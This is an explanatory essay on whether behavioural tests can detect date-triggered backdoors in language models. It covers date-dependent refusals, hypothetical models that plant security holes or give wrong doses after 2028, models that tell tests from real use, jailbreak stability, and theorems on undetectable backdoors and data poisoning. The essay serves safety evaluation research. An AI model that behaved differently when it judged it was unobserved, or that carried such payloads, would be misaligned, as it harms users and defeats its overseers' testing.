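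The researchers then swapped two collection dates. In one condition the newer version had a collection date of 16 July and the older one 17 July, and in the other the dates were reversed. Across 595 pages and five open models, giving the older version the date in the question lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models not to select by collection time did not help much. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points.

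When the question's date was written in English and the collection dates were left in numerals, the swap still lowered scores by 32 to 53 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 40 points when the older version's collection date exactly matched the question's date, but did not fall when that collection date was merely closer to the question's date than the other one. So a model with no known trigger can show a large, sharp and unjustified date effect that does not depend on how the date is written.

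Newer systems may do better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects with the Wikipedia pages. Switching on extended reasoning cut the loss in Qwen3.5-35B from 30 points to 11, whereas step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. These results don't necessarily conflict, because careful reasoning can establish which date matters in the hockey question, but an algebra question has nothing about the date to work out.

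### Llama models and impossible years

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most disruptive dates in any year, however implausible. Some dates sharply lowered the scores of the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU when the stated date was 17 January 3846, and 28.1 points on GSM8K when it was 1 May 1342. Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on MMLU when the date was 25 February 1941, and 20.8 points on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether replies obey instructions about their form, when it was 28 September 1963. None of the other four models had a statistically significant loss.

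At the 3846 date, 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 96 answers flipped from right to wrong and only one flipped the other way, mostly because the model stopped answering. A text search found the wording of a refusal in 33 of those 36 replies, and in none of the replies under the ordinary date. Some replies included objections to the date, such as "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

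For Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers read all 41 answers that went wrong on MMLU and IFEval at two dates in 1963. Twenty-five were refusals, ten were incorrect answers, and six broke a formatting rule while discussing the date. For example, when asked for a reply without commas, the model began by remarking that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date, and used commas in the remark. Only six of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Most were of the form "I can't help with that", which on its own gives a reader no sign that the date caused the refusal.

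Llama-3.2-3B kept most of its knowledge at the 1941 date. Its MMLU score fell by 18.8 points when it wrote a reply, but by only 5.2 points when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

### Why no simple date rule fits

If the stated date is in 1941, Llama's printed cutoff of December 2023 implies that the model learned things from eighty years in the future. Perhaps the model refuses whenever the stated date falls before the cutoff. To test this, Zahran and colleagues changed the cutoff line for Llama-3.2-3B and kept the date the same.

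| Cutoff line in the prompt | Is the stated date before the cutoff? | Loss on MMLU (25 February 1941) | Loss on IFEval (28 September 1963) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Yes | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Year 1900 | No | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Year 3000 | Yes | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Line removed | No cutoff given | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The second row supports the idea, because the loss nearly vanishes once the date comes after the cutoff. The third row counts against it. A cutoff in the year 3000 leaves the dates in the wrong order, so the loss should have stayed the same, but 40% to 61% of it disappeared. However, a cutoff in 3000 is itself strange, and with 96 questions these figures are rough. Two other results are harder to reconcile with a rule about order. Llama-3.1-8B did worst at a date in 3846, long after its cutoff, and 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which precede every model's cutoff, had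 no more effect on accuracy than random dates.

A threshold year, with normal behaviour on one side and refusals on the other, fits the results no better. The researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried about fifty years between 1 and 9999. Llama-3.2-3B has a band of bad years. It lost between 5 and 21 points on IFEval from 1800 to 1990, had recovered by 2000, and lost at most 8.3 points in the distant past or future. Llama-3.1-8B has no such band. It never lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K, even in the two years that had produced large losses on other days. It lost nothing on GSM8K at 14 July 1342, and it scored one point higher than usual on MMLU at 14 July 3846. Its losses depend on the full date. The day can also affect the smaller model, which lost 19.8 points on MMLU at 1 July 1963 and 5.2 at 14 July 1963.

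The reason these dates are harmful is unknown. A tester who knew nothing of this history and compared 17 January 3846 with 14 July of the same year would find refusals on about a third of MMLU questions with the January date and almost none with the July date. Repeatedly halving the interval would then lead the tester to an abrupt change between two neighbouring days, just as it would for a planted trigger.

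### Refusals at ordinary dates

Among the dates the researchers scored, every one that significantly lowered a model's accuracy was far outside 2024–2026. Refusals varied even less across plausible dates. Zahran and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. At every plausible date, the two Llama models, Granite and Mistral answered 97% to 100% of the requests they had answered under the baseline date. But on 28 September 1963, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31% of the harmless requests, up from 9%.

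Requests close to the edge of what a model will answer are less stable. The researchers collected 786 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. Between 68% and 85% of them still worked at other plausible dates. More than half failed on at least one of eight random dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. Because the researchers had picked prompts that worked on one particular date, the set was bound to include many that had only just succeeded. (Dates also shift the readings of monitors that watch a model's activations.)

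Every model in both studies scored unevenly across dates, so uneven scores are not evidence of a planted trigger. A jump in refusals of harmless requests from 5% at a date in 2027 to 71% at a date in 2028 would be much harder to attribute to ordinary variation, because no jump close to that size appeared at plausible dates. But the Llama models, which nobody is known to have tampered with, showed jumps of thirty points or more at stranger dates. So even a jump from 5% to 71% would show only that the date changed the model's behaviour, not that anyone trained it to change.

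## What it means to imitate date reasoning

A planted rule need not produce a jump in behavior at a particular date, because a trainer can teach a model to imitate reasoning about dates. But "imitating date reasoning" can mean four things. The model may give the same outputs as an honest model on every input. It may do so on all but a few inputs. It may copy only the gradual change in behavior across dates and give worse answers than the honest model. Or it may match the honest model through a different mechanism and behave differently once someone retrains it.

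The nurse's model, with its June 2025 cutoff and its growing warnings about drug doses, can serve as the honest one.

### Which imitations are dangerous

Suppose a company copies this model so well that R(x, d) is the same for every request x and every date d. A request here includes everything the model can read, including long conversations, pasted documents and web search results. A payload has to appear in some output, so if no output differs from the honest model's, the copy has no payload. It is then exactly as safe as the original for as long as nobody changes it.

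A model with a *hidden exception* matches the honest one except on rare inputs. The nurse gets the right dose and an appropriate warning on any date. But if the stated date is in 2028 or later and someone at one particular hospital asks for a login page, the model writes one with a security hole. This is dangerous even though almost every output is correct, because one bad login page could expose the records of every patient in the hospital.

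In an *unwarranted graded response*, the smooth change is itself the payload. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose in answer to 2% of dosing questions when the stated date is June 2025, and the rate rises by half a percentage point a month, to 8% after one year and 20% after three. It gives the same warnings as the honest model. The model's knowledge is the same at every stated date, so a later date doesn't justify getting a 2025 dose wrong. This is also dangerous, and the harm comes from answers to ordinary requests.

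A hidden exception is hard to find because the tester has to hit on the right input. The worsening doses turn up on common inputs, and the tester's difficulty is knowing the right answer. One way round it is to ask what dose the guideline of June 2025 recommended, under many stated dates. The correct answer never changes, so the error rate should stay roughly level. (A trainer could exempt questions worded like this one, and then a level error rate would prove little.)

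The fourth possibility is a model that gives the same outputs as the honest model on every input but computes them differently. The honest model calculates the number of months since its cutoff. The other has learned a fixed list, with a mild warning for 2026, a stronger one for 2027 and the strongest for 2028. If neither model uses a cutoff written in the prompt, no one can distinguish them by prompting. If the developer then trains both on text up to December 2027, the honest model will calculate a gap of two months in February 2028 and drop the warning, while the other will still give its strongest one.

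That would only be a nuisance, but a similar arrangement could be dangerous. Suppose a model has learned to write flawed code from 2028 on, but has also learned something that blocks this behavior on every input. Its outputs match those of a safe model. If a customer then fine-tunes the model for its own business and happens to weaken the block, the flawed code appears. The mechanism behind the model's outputs matters only if someone will change the model, which people often do.

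### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of the wrong mechanism producing the right outputs. He was arguing against the idea that being intelligent just means being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, though the number is enormous, because English has a limited number of words. A team of programmers could list all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, a machine could then find the listed conversations that start with it, pick one at random and type its second sentence. After the user's next remark, it would find those that start with all three sentences, type the fourth sentence of one of them, and continue this way for an hour.

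The machine's replies are as sensible as a person's, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, and the machine's processing is too elementary. The processing need not be like ours. If we met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, he would still call them intelligent.

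Block considers the objection that the machine cannot discuss the latest news if the programmers made their recordings before this year. In today's terms, it has a knowledge cutoff. He answers that an intelligent person can be just as ignorant, like a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, and that the programmers could update the recordings.

Another objection is that the machine could never exist. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested repairing that claim by counting a system as intelligent only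 if it replies sensibly without this explosion in the amount of searching. Block thinks the repair concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, so its inner processes prove nothing.

Someone who only cares what a system will do doesn't need to settle this dispute. Block stipulates that the two systems would respond alike to anything, so a complete list of replies is as safe as the speaker it copies, as long as no one changes the list.

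Real lists are incomplete, however, and dates are a likely subject for one. The figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ comes from the variety of things people can say, but fifty years contain only about 18,000 days. A model could easily store a level of caution for each date and handle the request itself in the ordinary way. If the training examples ended with 2035, the honest model would still grow more cautious in 2036, but the behavior of the model with the list can't be predicted. A tester can observe it by using dates in 2036.

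Changes to the system are harder to anticipate. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. He waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and takes the second's reply back to the first board. Block uses this to show that a performance can reflect someone else's intelligence. The example also shows how a mechanism can suddenly start to matter. If one grandmaster goes home, Jones has no more moves to copy, and nobody who had studied only his games would have expected his play to collapse.

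### Kripke's quus

A puzzle in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is closer to the hidden exception. Kripke presents it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), and scholars disagree about how much of it is Wittgenstein's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out as follows. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5, because what you meant by it in the past was *quus*:

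- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, in every other case

Your past answers cannot refute this. Even if you had worked out all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, every one would fit both rules. The same encyclopedia entry mentions *grue*, a related concept that includes a date. A thing is grue if it is green before some chosen time and blue from then on. If that time is the start of 2028, every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Likewise, normal replies at every date up to the end of 2027 fit both an honest model and one that starts planting security holes on 1 January 2028.

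The sceptic grants that you have a perfect memory and full knowledge of your own mind, and asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Citing a general instruction you learned at school doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

A more promising answer is that you meant plus because you were disposed to give the sum if anyone asked. Kripke raises three objections. Some numbers are too large for you to have any disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People also make mistakes, and if you were disposed to get a certain sum wrong, this account would make your wrong answer correct. Finally, meaning plus determines what you ought to say, but a disposition is only a fact about what you would say. Many philosophers still defend some version of the dispositional answer. Others hold that meaning plus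 is a basic fact that needs no account in other terms. Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that the fact the sceptic asks for does not exist and tries to show that we can properly talk about meaning without it.

The dispositional answer is enough for a tester, who wants to know whether the model will plant a security hole in 2028, not what it ought to do given what it meant by its earlier replies. The redefined quus doesn't matter to the tester either, because if two rules differ only on sums that nobody could ever attempt, nobody will see a wrong answer.

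The first version of quus is a threat because 68 + 57 is an ordinary sum, and a cash register that followed quus would undercharge customers. The two rules would make the machine behave differently, but its past record does not reveal which one it follows. A tester can find out by trying the sum, if the tester knows which sum to try. A formal argument covers the case where the tester doesn't.

### One model with two current years

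Ordinary models contain a harmless example of different mechanisms producing matching outputs. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the current year a model gives in its answers with the one its verb tenses imply. To find the tense year, they add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" after "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on, and compare the sum with the total for "is", "are" and "will". The tense year is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the present and future forms. The reported year is the average of the model's answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year.

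After OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had learned to follow instructions, both measures came to about 2023, the year its training data end. These results alone would suggest that both measures reflect a single estimate of the current year in the model.

The two years have different origins. The tense year comes from *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. It moved from 2021 to 2023 when pre-training switched to a second, smaller collection of text. At that point the model gave no consistent answer when asked the year directly. Its replies to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of fifteen years. Fine-tuning on example conversations brought every reply to 2023.

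To see how the model arrives at each year, the researchers used *causal interventions* on a larger version, OLMo2-7B. These change a quantity inside a model during a run to see how the output changes. In one intervention, they ran the model on two prompts with different years, such as 1960 and 2040, and copied part of its activations from the second run into the first. If that part carries the year, the model should continue the sentence about 1960 with "will" or "is". A search method found a single direction in the activations, at the last token of the year, that had this effect through much of the model. When they copied a random direction instead, the model produced the predicted tense in only 14% of pairs, the ones where the tense didn't need to change.

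In the early stages of processing, the swap also worked with numbers that were not years. The 1789 in a sum such as "999 − 1 + 1789" could replace a year more than 90% of the time, but this effect faded in later stages. A crude trigger that relied on these early activations might therefore react to the number in a file name like budget_2028.

The other intervention was a knockout, which sets the output of one component to zero over five successive layers at a single token. The knockouts that affected verb tense most were on the year itself in early layers and on the final word in later layers. There was no such pattern for the reported year. The knockouts that mattered most differed between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and often the first token mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time. The researchers conclude that the two years do not depend on the same pathway.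 Their evidence is stronger for the tense year, where they found a mechanism, than for the reported year, where they looked for a consistent mechanism and found none.

The researchers then tried to move both years in OLMo2-1B by stating a target year in the prompt, by retraining the model on conversations with every year shifted by a fixed amount, and by editing its weights directly. The table gives results for two of the eight targets.

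| Method | Reported year, target 1988 | Tense year, target 1988 | Reported year, target 2041 | Tense year, target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year stated in the prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Retraining on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Weight edit aimed at the reported year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense year | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

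Retraining moved the tense year when the target was fairly near. With a target of 2223, the model reported 2223, but its tense year was 2022. Each weight edit moved either the reported year or the tense year, as intended, and left the other roughly unchanged.

The first row uses a version of the model trained with a dated system prompt. This version also produced the success rates given earlier, 94.6% for the reported year and 1.7% for the tense year. Without that training, the success rates were 50.7% and 1.4%. The tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, although the targets ranged from 1900 to 2250.

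In nine larger models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 27 billion parameters, stating a year set the reported year correctly for between 23% and 100% of targets, and the tense year for between 0.3% and 53%. Size did not reliably predict the results. Gemma3-12B scored 99% on the reported year and 31% on the tense year, while the bigger Gemma3-27B scored only 30% and 26%. Gemma3-4B scored higher on the tense year (40%) than on the reported year (23%). The researchers ran the interventions and retraining only on OLMo models, so nobody has shown that the larger models separate the two years internally in the same way.

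This match is weaker than the one between the honest model and the model with a fixed list of warnings. It holds between two behaviours of a single model, and one line in the prompt is enough to break it. Also, nothing harmful depends on whether a model writes "was" or "is".

### What a stated date may fail to reach

The results of van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that changing the date in a prompt may not reliably test for a date trigger, because stating a date may not activate everything in a model that depends on the date. This is an inference, since they did not study models with triggers.

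Suppose a trigger depends on the tense year. A tester sets the date to 15 February 2028, and the model reports that the year is 2028 and calculates ages correctly. But its tense year is still about 2023, so the payload doesn't appear, and the tester records a pass for 2028. A year later, the developer continues pre-training on text from 2027 and 2028. The tense year moves forward, and the model begins to write flawed code whatever date the prompt gives.

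Nobody knows whether training would attach a trigger to something like verb tense. But a tester can easily check whether stating a date changes the year implied by the model's verb tenses, and can repeat the date tests whenever the developer retrains the model.

There may also be more than two such quantities to check. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models about things that change on a regular schedule, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an outdated answer 81% of the time. Their tense year was within a year of the cutoff, but their answer about the latest Olympics could be several years out of date.

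## The argument that a conditional policy can pass every test

Suppose a tester gets round that difficulty, so that the date in the prompt controls everything in the model that depends on the date. A model with a hidden exception could still pass the tests. The argument for this has three premises:

- Any set of tests is finite.
- A model can follow a rule that has exceptions.
- Two policies can give the same replies to every prompt in the set and different replies to some other prompt.

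If all three hold, the replies to those prompts cannot show which of the two policies the model follows.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A script can send a model a million prompts, but Block roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. The coding models from *Sleeper Agents* support the second premise, since their rule combined a year with a topic. The third follows if a model can learn an exception so narrow that the tests miss it.

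"Every test" here means every test in some finite set. For any such set, a policy can pass every test in it and still have an exception outside it. A policy that passed every possible test would have no payload.

### An older result about machines

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They often describe a program as a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each input makes the machine produce an output and may change its state. The tester has a full specification and a black box that should match it, but sees only the box's outputs. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace this framework to a 1956 paper by Moore. They point out that for any sequence of test inputs, it is easy to construct a faulty machine that gives the right outputs.

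A test can exercise every part of a specification and still miss an error. Gargantini's textbook chapter *Conformance Testing* gives a small example. The specification has three states and two inputs, *a* and *b*, which makes six combinations of state and input. The sequence *ababab* covers all six, and a correct machine outputs 011100. A faulty machine in which every input leads to the wrong state gives the same output, but the sequence *bababa* exposes the fault.

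A finite test can show whether a black-box machine matches its specification if the tester knows that the machine has no more states than the specification. Testing is especially easy if the tester can also put the machine into any chosen state and reliably read its current state. The test then takes 4 × (number of inputs) × (number of states) steps, or 24 for the example. Without a limit on the number of states, even a very long test may never reach the faulty part of the machine.

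None of these shortcuts works for a language model, because nobody can list the states it should have, and its billions of weights can hold far more rules than ordinary date reasoning needs.

### A caution curve with one exception

An invented example shows how well a hidden exception can score. Let m be the number of months between the nurse's model's June 2025 cutoff and the stated date, and suppose the model adds a warning to an answer about a drug dose with probability

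c(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − 12)/4)).

This S-shaped curve gives about 0.05 at the cutoff, 0.50 after 12 months and 0.95 after 24.

A second policy follows the same curve and gives the same doses, except when the stated date is in January 2028 (m = 31) and the question is about antivenom for a child. In that case, it gives a wrong dose and no warning.

The tester tries 36 months, from June 2025 to May 2028, with five ways of writing each date and 40 requests. That makes 36 × 5 × 40 = 7,200 prompts. Twenty of the requests are about doses that a guideline might revise, ten have timeless answers, five ask about the date itself, and five ask about a dose but include the current guideline. None mentions antivenom. Both policies get these scores, apart from random variation in the sampled replies:

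| Signature | Measure | Score of both policies |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Largest share of the total rise in warnings that falls between two neighbouring months | 6.5% (an even rise would give 2.9%) |
| Format generality | Gap in warning rates between formats at the same date | 0 points |
| Relevance | Rise in warnings from month 0 to month 24 on revisable doses, minus the rise on timeless questions | 91 points |
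| Coherence | Gap between the years implied by different answers | 0 years |
| Justification | Does the warning disappear when the prompt includes the current guideline, as the model's stated reason predicts? | Yes |

The grid even includes January 2028. The tester sends 200 prompts with that month, and the second policy handles all of them correctly.

Collecting more replies would not help, because both policies give every possible reply the same probability on each of the 7,200 prompts. Any set of results is therefore equally likely under either policy. Running the grid a thousand times would measure the caution curve very precisely but would not distinguish the two policies. Adding an antivenom question for every month would catch the policy with the antivenom exception, but it would miss a policy with an exception for some other rare treatment.

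### A gradual payload leaves evidence in ordinary replies

A tester can detect an unwarranted graded response from outputs by measuring accuracy separately from caution, because warnings can increase in a way that looks sensible while the doses get worse.

The table does this for the honest model and the worsening one described earlier, using questions about the June 2025 guideline.

| Months since cutoff | Warnings, both models | Correct June 2025 doses, honest model | Correct June 2025 doses, worsening model |
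|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 98% | 98% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% | 92% |
| 24 | 95% | 98% | 86% |

With 500 questions at each date, the fall from 98% to 86% is about seven standard errors. A steady decline would stand out because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no consistent trend in ordinary models' scores over a year.

Excessive caution can also be a payload, and it can be judged by comparing how often the model refuses with how often its knowledge is out of date. By the earlier arithmetic, a guideline that changes on average once in five years has about a one-in-three chance of having changed after 24 months. A model that refused 95% of dosing questions at that point would withhold about two correct answers for every outdated one. This leaves the nurse worse off whatever the cause. She could see the excess in her transcripts, but she could not tell from them whether someone deliberately trained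 it into the model or the model is just overcautious.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro turned the general argument into a theorem. In the notation introduced earlier, a policy is π(a | h, z), and the assumptions are:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. Policies can depend on z, which carries some information about whether a test is under way.
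3. Two different policies agree on all the histories in the test and disagree on some others.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test confined to those histories can identify which of the two policies a model has.

The proof calculates the probability of a particular transcript by multiplying the chance that the evaluator asks each question by the chance that the model gives each reply, then averaging over the possible values of z. The evaluator's questions depend on the transcript so far and not on which policy the model has. By the third assumption, the replies are equally probable under both policies. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both, and so does every score calculated from the transcripts.

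The proof is sound, but the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The second assumption does hardly any work in it, since an exception that depended only on the user's request would do just as well. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and accepts that tests might identify the policy if models could follow only very simple rules, which is much like limiting the number of states in a machine. What matters in practice is whether real models satisfy the third assumption. (Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to switch policies according to its system prompt, to show that such models exist.)

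A simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent, here a program that chooses moves, has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without touching lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, guardrails always line the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. A second agent also favours short routes. It takes the safe path if more than 90% of the guardrails are in place and a shortcut through the lava otherwise. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting, with these numbers of failures:

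| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 9 | 24 |
| Avoids lava only when it detects guardrails | 8 | 48,381 |

The difference is large, but the test was easy to pass because every layout had guardrails. A tester who removed them would have seen the second agent fail within a few attempts. Similarly, a crude date trigger goes undetected only if the tester never changes the date. The antivenom exception is harder to find because it requires a particular date and a particular topic together, and a tester can vary both widely without trying that combination.

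Santos-Grueiro also describes a third agent, which has learned to rely on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them. Its failures in use would come from fragility, not a preference for shortcuts, and its good test results would look the same as those of the other two agents.

### How far tests and use can differ

The same work gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and use. Suppose a given interaction is equally likely to be either. Let I be the *mutual information* between what the model receives and which of the two it is. This measures how much the input reveals about whether the model is in a test. In *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, it runs from 0, when the input reveals nothing, to about 0.69, when it reveals everything. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of reply. Then

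V ≤ √(2I).

The model's reply depends on whether it is in a test or in use only through its input, so the reply can't carry more information about the setting than the input does. If some kind of reply is more probable in use than in tests by V, the reply carries at least V²/2 nats of information about the setting. So V²/2 ≤ I, where I is the information the input carries about the setting.

If I is 0.005, then V is at most 0.1, so a model that wrote flawed code in 1% of tests could write it in up to 11% of replies in use. To limit the gap to one percentage point, I would have to be 0.00005, a hundred times smaller. Once I reaches 0.5, the formula allows a V of 1, so it no longer limits the difference between tests and use.

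The formula can also overstate the risk when applied to dates. Suppose half the test prompts give a date in 2026 and half in 2027, while half the requests in use come from 2027 and half from 2028. The year then reveals half the time whether a prompt is a test or a real request, I is about 0.35, and the formula allows a V of 0.83. If the year is the only clue, the real maximum is 0.5. A model that wrote flawed code whenever the year was 2028 would reach it, because it would write flawed code for half the requests in use and none of the test prompts.

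### Matching the dates

A tester can remove that clue by giving test prompts the same mix of dates as the prompts the model will get in use. If the requests were also alike, a rule such as "write flawed code from 2028 on" would then produce flawed code as often in tests as in use.

But the test prompts have to match in their combinations of dates and requests. A test set could contain the right share of prompts from January 2028 and the right share of antivenom questions, but no antivenom questions from January 2028.

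The model may also have other clues that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists the structure and formatting of prompts, the tools available to the model, and whether anything carries over from earlier interactions. The paper cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, even without explicit labels. Several weak clues can add up to a strong one over a long interaction. Tests with future dates lack real material from the intervening period, which is a conspicuous clue. In October 2026, a tester can write "January 2028" at the top of a prompt but can't fill the rest with the news, software versions and email threads of 2027.

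Matching changes the prompts, while another approach is to train the model so that its replies no longer depend on such clues. A clue can do harm only if it reaches the parts of the model that determine what it writes. Santos-Grueiro tried this training on several models, including some with a date trigger for insecure code. The training could suppress the insecure code, but it did not cleanly remove the clue from the model's activations. In some runs on other models, bad behaviour went away and then returned as the training pressure increased.

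Even perfect matching shows only that tests resemble use. If a payload appears on one request in a million in both testing and use, V is zero, but a test of 7,200 prompts will almost certainly miss the payload.

### Doubting every tested thing

One objection is that the argument would undermine all learning from experience. A pocket calculator that has got a million sums right might still follow some version of quus that departs from addition only at larger numbers. Hardly anyone distrusts calculators for this reason, so why should anyone distrust language models for it?

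By themselves, the three premises show that a hidden exception is possible, but not how likely one is. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers of science have long known that finite evidence fits many theories, and rejects the conclusion that testing is useless or that a well-behaved model is probably deceptive.

Still, models differ from calculators in important ways. A tester's sum looks just like a shopkeeper's, so a faulty calculator will probably not fail only for shopkeepers. But a prompt often contains signs of where it came from, and a model can respond to them, so its bad behaviour could be concentrated where nobody tests. Someone may also have a motive for putting it there. And engineers have the calculator's circuit diagram, which is much better evidence about untried sums than any number of tried ones.

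### Simpler rules

Another objection is that a rule without exceptions is simpler, and that simpler rules are more likely to be true. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't come from the tests. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of these results under one policy ÷ chance under the other).

The ratio in brackets is exactly 1 for the honest policy and the antivenom policy, so someone who thought the honest policy was a thousand times more likely before the 7,200 prompts should still think so afterwards.

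Simplicity counts heavily against any particular exception to the honest policy, but much less against there being an exception somewhere. Suppose that each yes-or-no choice needed to describe a rule halves its initial probability. If there are 1,000 topics and 36 months, singling out one combination takes about 15 choices, since 2¹⁵ is close to 36,000. This alone makes any particular exception about 36,000 times less likely than no exception. But there are also 36,000 places to put an exception, so this penalty cancels out when their probabilities are added together. The remaining penalty comes from the choices needed to describe the payload and to say that there is an exception at all. If this takes ten more choices, a policy with some exception is about a thousand times less likely than the honest one.

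These numbers depend on an invented scale of simplicity, and training may favour different rules. Santos-Grueiro answers the objection by noting that ordinary fine-tuning produced the switching Llama model without difficulty. This shows that a preference for simple rules doesn't stop someone from planting a complicated one. It is little evidence about rules that nobody intended, because the training examples taught that model to switch.

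### Tests that nobody can predict

A trainer who knew the 40 requests in the grid could put the exception outside them. So the tester might choose prompts at random, or choose each one after seeing the previous reply. The trainer then can't design the exception around the tests, although the tests may still miss a rare exception.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much error remains. Let ε be the share of test inputs that set off the payload, δ the share in use, L the extra harm when it goes off (on a scale from 0 to 1) and n the number of tests. If the tester draws inputs at random, there is a harmless model and a harmful one between which the tests discriminate so poorly that any estimate of the harm in use will be wrong, on average, by at least

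(δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 7,200 test prompts, L = 1, and a payload that activates on one input in 100,000 during testing and one in ten in deployment, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points. The true harm in this example is either 0 or 10%.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies may not help. If the inputs that trigger the payload are scattered as though at random, the next prompt has the same chance ε of being one of them, however the tester picks it. But the guaranteed error is then only (εL/4)(1 − nε), or about 2.3 in a million with the same figures, because inputs scattered this way are as rare in use as they are in tests.

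The objection is therefore partly right. If testers sample unpredictably from the requests that a model will receive, an exception they miss is probably also rare in use. An exception can be rare in tests but common in use only if the inputs change or someone knows which inputs trigger it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads with little snow and then used in a snowy region. The passage of time changes a model's inputs in the same way. Few requests collected in 2026 carry a date in 2028, but most requests collected in 2028 will. Testers can put new dates on old requests, but, as already mentioned, everything else in those requests still belongs to 2026.

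### Triggers with a secret key

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger together with its payload, and a *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that nobody without the secret key for triggering it can feasibly detect from the classifier's outputs or, for certain simple kinds of classifier, even from its weights.

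Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common kind of attack can't achieve this. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training examples, and the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If the trained model reliably responds to the right inputs, it has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same training procedure and just as many labelled examples could therefore learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

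Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this reasoning. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret key was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key was designed to make the rule hard to learn.

This is less reassuring for someone still looking for a trigger, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the payload, and a tester who has received 7,200 normal replies has none. The proof also assumes that the defender can inspect the model's weights. It doesn't cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, which is how the known cryptographic backdoors are planted.

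### Payloads that never appear

A payload that didn't appear in tests may still appear in use, and someone else may control how often it does. An exception too rare to find in testing may therefore still matter, although it harms nobody if no one ever sends the input that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests it on a sample of ordinary applications and finds it accurate. The firm then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount requested so that the classifier approves the loan. Such amounts hardly ever occur by chance, but the firm can produce one for every paying customer.

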